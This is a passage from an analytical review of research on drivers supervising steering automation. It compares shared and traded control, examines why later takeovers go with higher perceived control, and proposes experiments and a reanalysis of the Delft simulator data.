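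There is little direct evidence that drivers wait in this way. In the second Swedish experiment, two of the five people who hit the bag said they had decided not to intervene. In the third, three of the 16 who crashed said they had realised early that they needed to intervene. These cases do little to show that waiting is wise, and the drivers' reasons may have had more to do with the car or the harmless obstacle than with confidence in their own steering. Victor and colleagues did not ask drivers before the hazard appeared how sure they were that they could correct the car.

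### Telling a late notice from a late decision

Recordings of drivers' eyes, hands and feet can distinguish these cases better than a single reaction time can. The table shows what each case would probably look like in these recordings.

| | Noticed late | Noticed, but relied on the car | Noticed and chose to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the hazard | Late | Early | Early |
| Gaze as the danger grows | Often elsewhere | May stay on the hazard | Stays on the hazard or keeps returning to it |
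| Hands and feet before acting | Unprepared | Mostly unprepared | Hand ready on the wheel, foot over the brake |

Eye tracking can identify many drivers who noticed a hazard late, though a driver can look straight at a hazard without taking it in. It is much less useful for telling drivers who are relying on the car from those who are deliberately waiting, since both may be staring at the same motorcyclist. Hand and foot movements are more useful for that. The trusting drivers in the Swedish experiments looked surprised on time but were slow to reach for the wheel, which fits relying on the car better than being ready to correct it.

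Louw and colleagues found, however, that drivers often touched the wheel or pressed the brake without beginning an evasive manoeuvre, so they looked for a clear steering or braking action and traced it back to its start. Recording both the first touch and the start of this action would show how long a driver was ready before acting.

The Delft participants held the wheel throughout and had no pedals, so the position of their hands and feet would reveal little, but their steering torque might reveal more. In traded control, forces below the threshold for a reaction could be signs of preparation. A slow rise towards the threshold would suggest that the driver was ready and holding back, while a sudden jump from almost nothing would be more likely if he had only just noticed the danger.

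## The case that steering together gives more control and faster reactions

The Swedish track experiments found no sign that making drivers hold the wheel prevented crashes. But a driver holding a wheel that turns by itself isn't steering. Supporters of haptic shared control argue that drivers need to keep steering, continuously feeling the automation's forces through the wheel. Drivers who do so should feel more in control, notice errors sooner and react faster.

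Suppose the automation wrongly begins to turn, and the car accelerates sideways at 1 m/s². After half a second it has moved only 12.5 centimetres sideways, which is easy to miss by eye. But the steering wheel turns before the car moves sideways, and a driver already pressing lightly against it can feel the change immediately. In traded control, a driver holding the wheel can also feel it turn, but she is used to it turning without her, so she has less reason to treat the movement as an error.

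This would explain why the Delft drivers reacted sooner and felt more in control when they shared the steering. It would not explain why, within each mode, later reactions went with higher ratings of control. For example, a hypothetical driver might react after 0.5 and 1 second in two shared drives and rate her control 7 and 8, then react after 2 and 2.5 seconds in two traded drives and rate it 4 and 5. She reacts sooner and feels more in control when she shares the steering, but in each mode she gives the higher rating to the drive in which she reacted later.

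### Agency as the machine does more

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, an early experiment on automation and agency, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people with no particular flying expertise supervise a simulated aircraft. Avoiding a plane that blocked the route meant choosing a new heading, dialing it in and pressing a button to engage it. Depending on the block of trials, the computer did none of these steps, the first, the first two, or all three, and the participant did any that remained.

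After each block of nine trials, participants rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. The ratings fell with every step the computer took over. After each trial, participants also estimated the time between engaging the command and seeing whether it had worked, a measure based on intentional binding. Their estimates grew longer as automation increased, which the researchers interpret as a weaker sense of agency. Across the four levels, the average within-participant correlation between the two measures was −0.84.

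People can be expected to feel they caused less when they do less, and each correlation used only four points. The more interesting result is that agency fell even when participants still pressed the final button. They felt less responsible for the result when the computer, rather than they, had chosen the heading. A driver whose hands are kept busy may therefore still feel less responsible if the automation picks the path and she only helps to follow it.

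The experiment did not measure reaction times. The argument for shared control depends on people who feel more agency also performing better, which Berberian and colleagues left for later research to test.

Steering is also more continuous than pressing a button, which seems to matter. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), two groups of 30 people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. They were not told that the computer removed a fixed share of their error. If a participant was 10 millimetres off centre, the cursor appeared 6.7 millimetres off at 33% automation and 1 millimetre off at 90%. At 100%, it followed the target perfectly as long as the participant kept moving the joystick.

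Participants felt more in control with 33% automation than with none. Their ratings then levelled off and fell only when automation exceeded 90%. At 100%, they felt less in control than with no automation, even though they rated their performance higher than at any other level. Their control ratings evidently reflected more than how well they thought the task had gone.

Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution may be enough to preserve an operator's sense of agency. This is encouraging for the comfort of shared control but somewhat worrying for its safety, because at 90% automation participants still felt in control even though they had little influence over their remaining error. A driver sharing the steering in that proportion might feel in control of a car they could barely redirect if the automation made a mistake.

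### Help that goes along with the driver

Research on driving suggests that people lose less agency when the automation does what they wanted anyway. In a simulator study described in a review by Wen and colleagues, the car intervened in the steering only when it was leaving the road. Drivers still felt less agency than in manual driving, probably because they could easily tell when the system had intervened. By contrast, operators of a remote-controlled construction machine felt almost as much agency as in manual control when the computer blended an ideal path with their own movements, but much less when it steered towards the goal in its own way.

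The review connects this to research on people who act together. When two people shared an intention, both the one who decided and the one who followed felt strong agency. When their intentions conflicted, only the decider kept that feeling. A driver who feels the wheel guide him around a bend might be content to follow. If the wheel then pulls towards a motorcyclist and he overrules it, he becomes the decider, so the conflict would not necessarily make him feel less in control.

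In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) tested shared intentions in an emergency. Nineteen men drove at about 60 km/h in a simulator until another car cut in 30 metres ahead and abruptly slowed to either 28.8 or 46.8 km/h. They had to brake and then follow it at a steady distance. In half of the 40 trials, the system began braking 100 milliseconds after the other car slowed. Drivers in pilot tests had taken about 700 milliseconds to reach the brake. In the more dangerous trials, where the other car slowed to 28.8 km/h, the gap was closing at 8.7 metres a second, so braking about 600 milliseconds earlier could save about 5 metres.

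Drivers felt equally in control with and without assistance (p = 0.888), and their average ratings were above 5.1 out of 7 in every condition. With assistance, they rated their own driving higher and afterwards kept a steadier speed, though not a detectably steadier distance. The assistance therefore eased the usual trade-off in which drivers give up some agency for better performance.

However, the researchers had not told the drivers that the system existed, so some drivers may have thought the car's braking was their own. The sample was also only big enough to detect a moderately large change in agency, so a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed. The researchers measured performance from four seconds after the other car slowed and did not analyse how quickly the drivers braked. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that people who keep their sense of agency react sooner. The automation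 was also always right, so the experiment did not test how drivers react when it is wrong, as a supervising driver must.

Wen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that suggests driver assistance can be too good. It compared three automatic braking systems: one that missed half of the potential collisions, one that detected them all, and one that detected them all but also raised false alarms. Drivers with the least sensitive system were the most engaged and completed the course without a collision. Many of the drivers with the other two systems failed to respond in time to risks that the system had not detected. The first group may have stayed alert because the car regularly left them something to do. Shared steering also gives drivers something to do, but it doesn't depend on the system missing dangers.

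How much control shared steering leaves drivers depends on the strength of the guidance. In a haptic steering study discussed in the review by Wen and colleagues, drivers' gaze and steering movements became less closely linked as the level of automation rose. Under strong guidance, a driver may do little more than hold a moving wheel, much as in traded control.

### Abbink against de Winter

The paper by de Winter and colleagues grew out of ten years of debates between its three authors in front of students. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer tries to reconcile the two positions.

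Researchers have long associated automation with problems including lost awareness, fading skills and over-reliance. Abbink blames these on the decision to trade control between driver and car, since engineers could instead connect the same automation to the driver through forces on the wheel. He argues that trading works in aviation because airlines select and train pilots, who fly in pairs and usually have much more time to respond, whereas drivers are amateurs who may have a second or two.

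Abbink compares shared control to riding a horse, where rider and animal sense each other's intentions through small forces. Constantly feeling the automation's steering should teach a driver where it is reliable and where it wavers. He argues that drivers should share control as long as they are responsible for the automation's failures, and that trading control is better once the manufacturer takes responsibility.

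De Winter replies that horse riding is difficult and exceptionally dangerous. His more serious objection is that shared control keeps the unreliable human in the loop for little benefit. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road strayed from the lane centre by an average of 8.7 centimetres when steering alone and 7.4 centimetres with shared control. They also drove faster with shared control, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. Drivers who feel well supported may offset the extra safety by driving faster, much as happened with anti-lock brakes. The same study found that reducing the guidance above a certain speed could prevent this.

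De Winter also doubts that the forces keep drivers as well informed as Abbink hopes. A driver who grips the wheel loosely or happens to follow the system's planned path may feel almost nothing, and may therefore not know whether the system is on. If that path conflicts with the lane the driver wants, she feels an opposing torque and may switch the system off in annoyance. In a survey of commercial systems, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because the lane-keeping assistance was uncomfortable.

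Petermeijer finds gaps in both arguments. He considers it plausible that physical contact keeps drivers mentally engaged, but says there is little evidence for it. After long use, a driver might hold the wheel while thinking about something else. His team compared shared and traded control on a test track, using the same steering algorithm for both, which guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Traded control made drivers take over completely, while shared control let them correct the path but resisted their steering. Drivers preferred shared control in those conditions, although either type could become annoying.

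### When the automation suddenly fails

The most striking evidence for shared control is a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, which both sides of the debate discuss. The automation failed without warning just before a curve, so drivers had to steer manually. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had been using traded automation left the road.

De Winter objects that a complete sensor failure at the worst possible moment, with a driver who doesn't understand the system's limits, is rare in practice. He expects engineers to find and remove such faults by studying incidents, as they do in aviation. This is a reasonable objection to using the experiment to estimate overall crash risk, but it doesn't change the finding that sharing control helped drivers once the failure had happened. Rare failures may even be harder to catch. Under the "lumberjack"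 hypothesis, which the paper mentions, automation that performs better in routine conditions causes more trouble when it fails.

A better reason not to apply the result directly to the Delft experiment is that the failures differed. In the 2008 failure, the steering help disappeared and the driver had to keep steering, whereas in the Delft failure the automation steered towards the motorcyclist. Shared steering gives a driver practice at the wheel in both cases, but in the Delft failure she also has to overcome the steering motor.

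De Winter uses an experiment by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) to show how much this can matter. In a simulator, automatic steering avoided a pedestrian, did nothing, or swerved into oncoming traffic. He calculates what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%.

| Form of control | Expected collisions in 1,000 emergencies |
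|---|---|
| Automation steers alone | 10 |
| Shared control with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control with weak guidance | 228 |

Sharing caused more collisions because it needed a correct steering input from drivers who had very little time. De Winter adds that automation which crashed in 25% of emergencies would still do better than sharing. If this includes the strong guidance, we can work out how often drivers must have crashed when it misled them. Let *c* be their crash rate when the automation was right and *w* their crash rate when it was wrong. The table and the additional claim give

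0.99*c* + 0.01*w* = 0.055 and 0.75*c* + 0.25*w* > 0.25

Together these require *w* to be above about 0.86, meaning that drivers would have crashed in more than about 86% of the cases in which strong guidance swerved into traffic, even with their hands on the wheel. Guidance strong enough to prevent a driver's mistake can evidently be too strong for the driver to override when the automation makes one.

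These figures are weaker evidence against shared control as a way of supervising a car. The traded version disconnected the driver's wheel, and its 10 collisions match the 10 wrong manoeuvres, so it tests the automation alone and not a supervisor's ability to override it. Emergency steering also suits machines because they can respond before a person could. Abbink therefore wants to exclude emergency steering systems from the debate, and de Winter accuses him of removing an inconvenient counterexample. They seem to be answering different questions, since saving drivers from danger and letting drivers catch automation errors are separate jobs that may need different designs.

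The paper's common ground is that the choice between trading and sharing control depends on how complex the surroundings are. Trading works well on a simple motorway, where the system can usually request a takeover early and drivers with plenty of time rarely make mistakes. On more complicated roads, errors can appear without notice, and a driver who is already steering can correct them as they happen. In dense city traffic, even shared control may fail, leaving the driver to steer alone.

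This is sensible, but Abbink and colleagues describe the relationship as hypothetical. The country road in the Delft simulator would probably count as moderately complex, where they expect sharing to do best. But without a way to measure complexity, someone could call a road simple or complex after seeing which mode performed best. Abbink also co-wrote the Delft study, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent support.

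### Comparing ways of taking over

Several experiments have compared ways of returning control to a driver. Most examined takeover requests, so they test only part of the claim about supervision.

In *Highly Automated Driving*, van Dintel (2019) had 30 people do another task while a simulated car drove them at 100 km/h in a moving simulator. The car requested a takeover either five or seven seconds before it reached its limits. In one drive, the driver gained control as soon as he intervened. In the other, the automation weakened when he intervened but kept gently helping him steer. Van Dintel and his supervisors later published the comparison as *SAE Level-3 Automation* (van Dintel, Petermeijer and de Vries, 2021).

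Drivers held a steadier path with the shared transition, but they passed obstacles with less room to the side. They also steered against the motor more when they had only five seconds, possibly because the guidance planned every lane change to last four seconds. A driver who took two seconds to respond would have had three left, and so would have needed to change lanes faster than the guidance planned.

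An account in Autonomous Vehicle International, apparently of the same study, reports no difference in reaction time or in the drivers' questionnaire answers. There was no reason to expect a difference in reaction time, because in both conditions the automation drove by itself until the driver intervened, and sharing began only after the driver had reacted. The result is therefore no evidence for or against the idea that sharing control beforehand speeds reactions. The questionnaire measured acceptance of the system, not perceived control.

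Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving*, varied what drivers did before a critical takeover. They analysed data from 88 people who rode at 130 km/h while watching for numbers on a display. Some saw the display projected on the windscreen in line with the road, and others saw it down near the gear lever. Half the drivers also had to take over four times along the way and steer for at least 30 seconds each time. After 13 minutes, two crashed vehicles appeared behind a curve, less than five seconds ahead, and the car requested a takeover.

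Drivers with the windscreen display put their hands on the wheel sooner, but the earlier periods of manual driving had no clear effect on this. Both measures shortened the time drivers took to switch off the automation by steering, braking or pressing a button. Drivers who had both were 0.55 seconds faster than those who had neither, a time in which the car travels almost 20 metres at that speed, and they varied their steering 37% less. Having only one of the measures did not produce a significant improvement over having none.

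The pattern suggests that seeing the road helps drivers get ready, while recent practice helps them begin the manoeuvre. But drivers got that practice by trading control with the automation more often, and none of them shared control with it. The experiment therefore supports keeping drivers involved, but it does not show that they have to feel the automation through the wheel. Dillmann and colleagues also excluded 52 of the 140 people they recruited, mostly because of simulator errors. The 0.55-second benefit applies to drivers who were allowed to look away, unlike drivers at Level 2. The team asked about acceptance but did not measure perceived control.

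### Why sharing can also slow the driver down

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) found the opposite of what supporters of shared control would predict in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*. They tested 32 drivers in an automated car that was following another car. The car ahead braked hard either when the automation requested a takeover or one second later. In the manual version, the driver received full control. In the shared version, the computer gave equal weight to the driver's inputs and inputs recorded earlier from an expert driver.

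Drivers generally took longer to press the brake when control was shared. The researchers suggest that people may put off braking when they have help. Even so, the smallest time to collision was larger with shared control, both when the car ahead braked at once (p = 0.044) and when it braked later (p = 0.024). The outcome was safer despite the slower reaction because the driver was no longer the only one controlling the car.

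The delay may be very small. The researchers divided the drivers into three groups according to how sharing control had changed their safety in the urgent scenario. Combining the groups' averages gives a delay of about 0.07 seconds, with a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily be zero. The paper reports no significance test for the overall delay and describes the reaction times in urgent situations as too scattered to show a common trend. Some drivers also crashed in the urgent scenario while sharing control.

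The form of sharing matters. De Winter and colleagues distinguish haptic shared control from systems that mix two separate inputs in software. Zhou and colleagues used the second kind, so their drivers felt no force from the computer and had to judge its help by watching the car. Mixing may also weaken a good reaction. If the recorded expert was not braking at the same point on the road, a driver who pressed the pedal fully would have got only half of the intended braking. This would fit the results of the one driver who did clearly worse with sharing. That driver reacted 0.8 seconds faster than in manual control but slowed down less effectively and reported a much higher workload.

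The three experiments differ in what drivers did beforehand and in when timing stopped.

| Study | Before the takeover | Timed response to the request | Effect on reaction time | What drivers rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Dintel | Did another task | Takeover | No difference, according to the trade-press account | Acceptance |
| Dillmann and colleagues | Did another task, with or without periods of manual driving | Switching off the automation | Up to 0.55 s faster with road view and practice | Acceptance |
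| Zhou and colleagues | Monitored the road | Pressing the brake | Generally slower when shared | Workload |

How shared steering affects reaction time probably depends most on whether the automation is reducing the danger or causing it. In Zhou's experiment, a driver could reasonably wait if the shared system was already making the situation safer. In a silent steering failure, the system creates danger, and a driver who feels the wheel turn the wrong way has a reason to act immediately. Sharing could therefore speed up a driver's reactions to bad steering but slow the same driver's reactions when the automation is handling part of the problem.

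The point at which sharing begins also matters. Drivers in all three experiments had handed over the driving before the request, so they had not been feeling and correcting the automation's steering when the danger arose. The Delft drivers had been doing so, and George and colleagues measured both their reaction times and their perceived control. The evidence that shared steering improves reaction times and perceived control together therefore comes mainly from that one small experiment.

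## Where the explanations part, and what would decide between them

Complacency, large corrections and a slowly developing danger could each lead a driver to react late and then rate their control as high. Shared steering would not produce this pattern, though it could explain why one mode had both faster reactions and higher ratings. The explanations' predictions differ on four questions that researchers could test. In the table, "the link" means that later reactions go with higher ratings.

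| Question | Complacency | Large corrections | Expectation and unfolding danger | Shared steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the feeling of control come before the delay? | Yes | No, the rescue creates it | A gentle failure can produce both | Yes, but it goes with faster reactions |
| Does the link hold within one driver? | Yes, if confidence changes from drive to drive | Yes | Yes, if some failures develop more slowly than others | Predicts a difference between modes, not this link |
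| Does it vanish once correction size is held fixed? | No, though it may weaken | Yes | Not unless the failures also develop alike | No clear prediction |
| Does it grow with long, reliable use? | Yes | No | Delays grow, but the link need not | The gap between modes may grow |

Deliberate waiting and complacency predict the same answers to every question except the last. If drivers are waiting deliberately, they learn from correcting errors that they have time to wait, so a long period without errors should not teach them to wait longer.

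### Whether the feeling comes before or after

The Delft drivers rated their control after each drive, so the way the drive ended may have affected the rating. *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation* argues that good performance can make people feel they control an object that a system is moving for them. A driver who gets past the motorcyclist may therefore report more control than she felt when the car began to turn.

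*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports a link in the opposite direction from another simulator experiment at Delft. In it, 57 people each took over from an automated car nine times. The car requested each takeover seven seconds before it would have reached a crash on the road ahead. Across 466 usable takeovers, drivers who felt less capable of handling the task generally took longer to make their first deliberate response.

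Feeling capable is close to feeling in control, but the two results do not necessarily conflict. Because of the request, drivers did not have to notice a failure themselves, which is the step that complacency should delay. Liang and colleagues also varied the traffic and the difficulty of the drivers' memory tasks. A hard task could have both slowed drivers and made them feel less capable. Drivers again gave their ratings afterwards, so a slow takeover may have lowered their confidence.

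### One driver or many

The link between two measures can be different within a person than between people. *To center or not to center?* gives the hypothetical example of typing. A person who types faster than usual makes more mistakes, but people who type fast on average make fewer, because they have had more practice.

Something similar could happen among drivers. *Perceived invulnerability in traffic*, a review of research on drivers' illusions about their own safety, connects an exaggerated sense of control with speeding and phone use, and describes such illusions as especially common among young or inexperienced drivers. A driver with this outlook might react late and rate their control highly in all eight Delft drives. Perceived control and delay could then be correlated across the group even if nobody reacted later on the drives in which they felt more in control.

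The Delft model's single slope for reaction time is a weighted average of the within-driver and between-driver links. The weights depend on how much reaction times and ratings vary. Suppose half of the variation in reaction time came from differences between drivers' averages, and drivers' baseline ratings varied as much as one driver's ratings did from drive to drive. With eight drives per driver, the within-driver link would get about 90% of the weight.

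If the within-driver link were zero, the between-driver slope would have to be about 2.4 to produce the reported 0.238. That is implausibly steep, so the Delft result probably reflects changes within drivers to a large extent. However, this estimate depends on the assumed variation, so a direct analysis would be better than guessing the weights.

### Why the comparison of modes doesn't test complacency

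George and colleagues doubt the complacency explanation because drivers reacted faster in shared control, the mode that made them feel more in control. Some invented data show why this result doesn't contradict that explanation.

| | Ratings of control in three drives | Reaction times in the same drives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control | 7, 8, 9 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 s |
| Traded control | 4, 5, 6 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 s |

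Within each mode, reactions are 0.1 seconds slower for each extra point of perceived control. With sharing, however, average perceived control is three points higher and the average reaction is 0.8 seconds faster. Pooling all six drives without regard to mode would therefore give a fairly strong negative correlation (−0.76) between perceived control and reaction time.

This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which two variables are related in one direction across a population and in the opposite direction within its subgroups. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue that the paradox is more common than researchers think, and most likely when researchers use data on one level, such as a population, to draw conclusions about another, such as its subgroups.

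These numbers fit two explanations equally well: complacency could slow reactions, or late reactions could raise ratings. Suppose each point of perceived control slows a driver by 0.1 seconds. The three extra points with sharing would then slow drivers by 0.3 seconds. If sharing also speeds reactions by 1.1 seconds because drivers are already steering, they would end up 0.8 seconds faster. Alternatively, late reactions could raise ratings within each mode, while drivers rate sharing higher for other reasons.

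The comparison would count against complacency only if perceived control were the sole difference between the modes. George and colleagues suggest elsewhere in their discussion that shared control may counteract complacency by keeping drivers engaged. If so, shared control affects reaction time through engagement, not only through perceived control, and their objection fails. The comparison between modes neither refutes nor supports complacency within a mode.

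### Separating delay from the size of the correction

When every failure develops in the same way, a driver who reacts later usually has to steer harder. To separate how late drivers react from how hard they steer, researchers need failures that differ in severity.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, created 28 silent failures. Twenty people supervised a simulated car on a bend at about 29 km/h, and in each trial the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. It would have left the road after 2.2 seconds in the most severe failure and after more than 9 seconds in the gentlest ones. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel and then steered back.

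The next table gives typical responses to four of the failures, calculated from the coefficients of the team's fitted models.

| Time until the car would leave the road | Reaction time | Time left at takeover | Largest steering movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 32° |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s | 20° |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s | 14° |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s | 12° |

Across these failures, slower reactions went with smaller corrections, but within any one failure they went with larger corrections, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.68. If drivers had also rated their control, the correction explanation would predict the highest ratings after severe failures, when drivers reacted early but steered hard, while the unfolding-danger explanation would predict them after gentle failures. Mole and colleagues describe no such ratings, but their method would work well for collecting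 them.

In half the trials, they also had drivers listen for target letters in a stream of spoken letters. This slowed the drivers' reactions by 0.19 seconds on average but barely changed the average size of their largest steering movement. An experimenter could use such a task to test whether delay alone raises ratings, although a demanding task might directly lower the feeling of control.

### What long, uneventful use would change

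The Delft drives were a poor test of complacency because the automation failed in every one of them. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a failure in the next drive as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of failures in *n* previous drives. After four failures in four drives, the estimate is 5/6, or 83%. For a commuter who has had a hundred drives without a failure, it is 1/102, or about 1%. Drivers don't calculate like this, but the Delft participants had good reason to keep watching.

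When everyone watches closely, complacency can affect reactions only slightly. The average delay in noticing an error is half the time between checks, so if nobody went more than 0.6 seconds without checking the road, differences in monitoring could explain at most about 0.3 seconds of difference in average delay. The Delft team studied conditions in which complacency should be weakest, so the link they found between control and delay isn't strong evidence for it, and finding no link would have been only weak evidence against it on real roads.

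Mole's drivers also faced repeated failures, so the team treats its predictions as a best case. It cites an estimate that drivers respond about a second later to their first takeover request than drivers who have already experienced one. In the team's simulations of failures on ordinary bends, an extra second of delay would let the car leave its lane more than 75% of the time.

Recordings from real roads avoid this problem. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers, about two-thirds of them with carmakers' own assistance systems. The clips record steering torque and which driver took over, so researchers could compare takeovers by the same person.

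But each clip centres on the moment when the system switched off, not on the start of an error, and many takeovers involved no error at all. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had already begun to intervene before the system switched off. The data therefore don't give reaction times to silent failures, and they include no ratings of control. The data could still show whether drivers let a danger grow further before stepping in as they get used to a system, if enough drivers contributed recordings over several months.

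### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would change how much control drivers feel they have without changing how much they actually have. Psychologists already do this with simpler tasks. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events* describes a procedure in which people press one of two keys to try to make a happy face appear. The key they press makes no difference, but they report some control when the face appears 75% of the time and little or none when it appears 25% of the time. *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* used a similar method with a light bulb and found that people felt more in control the more often it lit up.

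This method would be a problem in a car, because if the car recovered from more of its errors in one group, those drivers would also have a reason to trust it more. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, people often claimed control over events they had not influenced, mainly when their actions happened to coincide with the events. An experimenter could therefore avoid this problem by changing the timing of drivers' actions and leaving the car's behaviour alone.

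Suppose drivers practise in a simulated car that makes small, harmless drifts and recovers from them at preset times. Now and then they are prompted to nudge the wheel lightly, but they aren't told that the nudge has no effect. Half the drivers get the prompt just before each recovery, so their nudges seem to work, while the others get it at unrelated moments. Both groups see the same drifts and recoveries, and both practise overriding the automation with a firm turn of the wheel, which always works. The two groups should end up with the same actual control but different beliefs about it.

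Trust could still change along with those beliefs. *EMMI (2022)*, a project on trust in automated driving, reports that people trust an automated system more when they can overrule it, even if they never do, so the experimenters should measure trust separately. They could also add a third group whose introduction to the car raises trust without suggesting that nudges work. If only that group reacted late, trust in the car would be a better explanation than drivers' confidence in themselves.

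Drivers would rate their control at irregular intervals throughout the drive, so that a question would not warn them of a failure, and again after the failure. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) used simulators to study how trust changed during error-free driving and when the car requested a takeover or malfunctioned, and the same approach could work for perceived control. If complacency explains the delay, the rating before the failure should predict the delay. If large corrections create the feeling of control, the size of the correction should predict how much the rating rises after the failure. The results could support both explanations.

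After the failure, drivers should also say separately whether they could have overruled the car at any time and whether their own steering got them past the hazard. Answering two questions shouldn't be too much of a burden, since drivers in the braking experiment by Wen and colleagues gave separate spoken ratings of agency and performance after each of 40 short drives.

Experimenters should vary the failure itself, changing both how quickly the danger grows and how far the driver has to move the car. In the earlier example of a conflict three seconds away, a driver who reacts after 0.5 seconds and has to move 1.5 metres needs a sideways acceleration of 0.48 m/s². A driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds needs the same acceleration if she only has to move 54 centimetres. Experimenters can therefore set the distance so that some late reactions require no more steering than early ones. A conflict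 that requires a shorter move may also look less dangerous, so they have to vary how quickly the danger grows independently of the distance.

A fair test of complacency would give half the drivers a long period without failures, preferably over several days, and the rest regular small errors. Drivers should also have something else they could do. *From Awareness to Intent (2026)*, which studies silent failures at Level 2, describes an earlier experiment in which drivers occupied with another task responded more slowly when lane keeping silently failed. Eye tracking would show whether a driver who reacted late had looked away or had watched the danger and waited.

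Comparing a driver's own reactions over time is difficult because it takes several failures, and each makes the next less surprising. The random assignment to groups can show whether perceived control causes delay with only one failure per driver, but it requires many drivers. If reaction times varied between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds, detecting a 0.3-second difference between two equal groups with 80% probability would take about 128 drivers. Testing whether long, reliable use makes that difference 0.3 seconds larger would take about 512. Later sessions with occasional failures could then test whether perceived control and delay are linked within individual drivers.

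### A cheaper first step

Before recruiting 500 drivers, researchers could reanalyse the public Delft data. They should begin by measuring steering only from the start of the failure until the car has passed the motorcyclist. The Delft road had winding stretches, so a longer window could include ordinary steering through bends. In *Silence Is Not Assurance (2026)*, an analysis of lane-keeping systems in production cars, the median driver torque was 135 in the system's raw units when the driver was steering and 30 when the system was. Most of the high values came from drivers steering through turns.

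Torque alone would not be enough, because drivers sharing control also had to push against the motor. The analysis should include the steering angle or the car's sideways movement too, and define the start of a reaction the same way for both modes.

The next step is to separate each driver's average from the changes around it. *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* sets out a "within–between" model that does this. Adapted to the Delft data, with *R* as the reaction time in one drive and *R̄* as that driver's average in the same steering mode, it would be

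rating = *a* + *W*(*R* − *R̄*) + *B* × *R̄* + *S* × steering + *N* × drive number + *M* × mode + *u* + *e*

Here *u* is the driver's personal baseline and *e* is the unexplained remainder. *W* measures whether a driver gives higher ratings after reacting later than usual, and *B* measures whether drivers who are slow on average give higher ratings. The drive number accounts for practice. If *W* is close to zero and *B* is positive, the link comes from differences between drivers. If *W* is positive but shrinks towards zero once the analysis includes steering during the failure, that supports the correction explanation. A further version should let *W* vary between drivers, in case a few people produced most of the result.

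The order of the drives also allows a rough test of whether feeling in control comes first. If the complacency explanation is right, higher ratings of control after one drive should be followed by slower reactions in the next. With 24 drivers and eight drives each, there are up to 168 pairs of a rating and the next drive's reaction time. Many pairs would involve a change of steering mode, though, and practice could raise both ratings and reaction times. Subtracting each driver's average rating could also distort the result, because that average includes ratings she gave after the reaction being predicted.

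The reanalysis may leave the correction explanation undecided. In Mole's data, the correlation between reaction time and steering size averaged 0.61 within a failure type. If it is as strong in the Delft data, including both in the model would widen the 95% interval for reaction time by about a quarter. The interval would then run from about 0 to 0.48 even if the slope stayed at 0.238. So a loss of statistical significance alone would not show that large corrections explain the link; the slope would also have to shrink.

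## What this means for the design of takeovers

Carmakers have to design takeovers long before anyone knows why the Delft drivers felt more in control after reacting late. Some design choices make sense whichever explanation is right, while others would help under one explanation but do nothing, or even some harm, under another.

George and colleagues draw three recommendations from their experiment. Intervening should take no effort, the car should make its intentions clear through touch, sight and sound, and drivers should always know who has authority. Their data support some parts of this advice better than others.

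| Recommendation | What supports it in the experiment | What the experiment left out |
|---|---|---|
| Effortless intervention | Comments on easy overriding; drivers felt less understood after more conflict at the wheel | Heavier and lighter versions of the same override |
| Clear signals of intent | Comments that gentle forces through the wheel helped people understand the car | Displays and sounds |
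| Clear allocation of authority | Comments that each mode gave the driver a definite role | A car that left the driver's role unclear |

Effortless intervention has the best support, because the link between conflict and feeling understood was the team's only correct prediction about ratings. But feeling understood is not the same as being safe. The team also argues that intervening should be easy because, according to earlier studies, trust can delay takeovers.

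Every drive tested a failure of the automation, so the experiment did not examine what happens when the car is right and the driver is wrong. For example, a car might be steering away from a vehicle in the driver's blind spot, and an effortless override would let the driver steer back into it. George and colleagues suggest future research on such situations. For now, their evidence supports making the car's mistakes easy to correct, but it does not establish that every override should be effortless.

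### How hard the driver has to push

In traded control, the torque threshold for overriding the automation delays every takeover. If the driver's torque grows at a steady rate, the delay is the threshold divided by that rate. A hesitant driver who adds 2 newton-metres each second reaches the Delft threshold of 0.2 newton-metres in 0.1 seconds, but would need 1.5 seconds to reach a threshold of 3. A frightened driver who adds 10 newton-metres each second would reach them in 0.02 and 0.3 seconds. (The rates and the higher threshold are illustrative.) A high threshold therefore mainly delays early, gentle corrections, which designers should want to encourage. With a very low threshold, a driver shifting his grip may switch off the automated steering without noticing.

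How much a lighter steering override would help depends on why drivers react late. If they are complacent, it does little for those who aren't watching the road, and it may strengthen their belief that they can always intervene in time. If they expect the car to handle the situation, most of the delay occurs before they turn the wheel, and a lighter override can't shorten that part.

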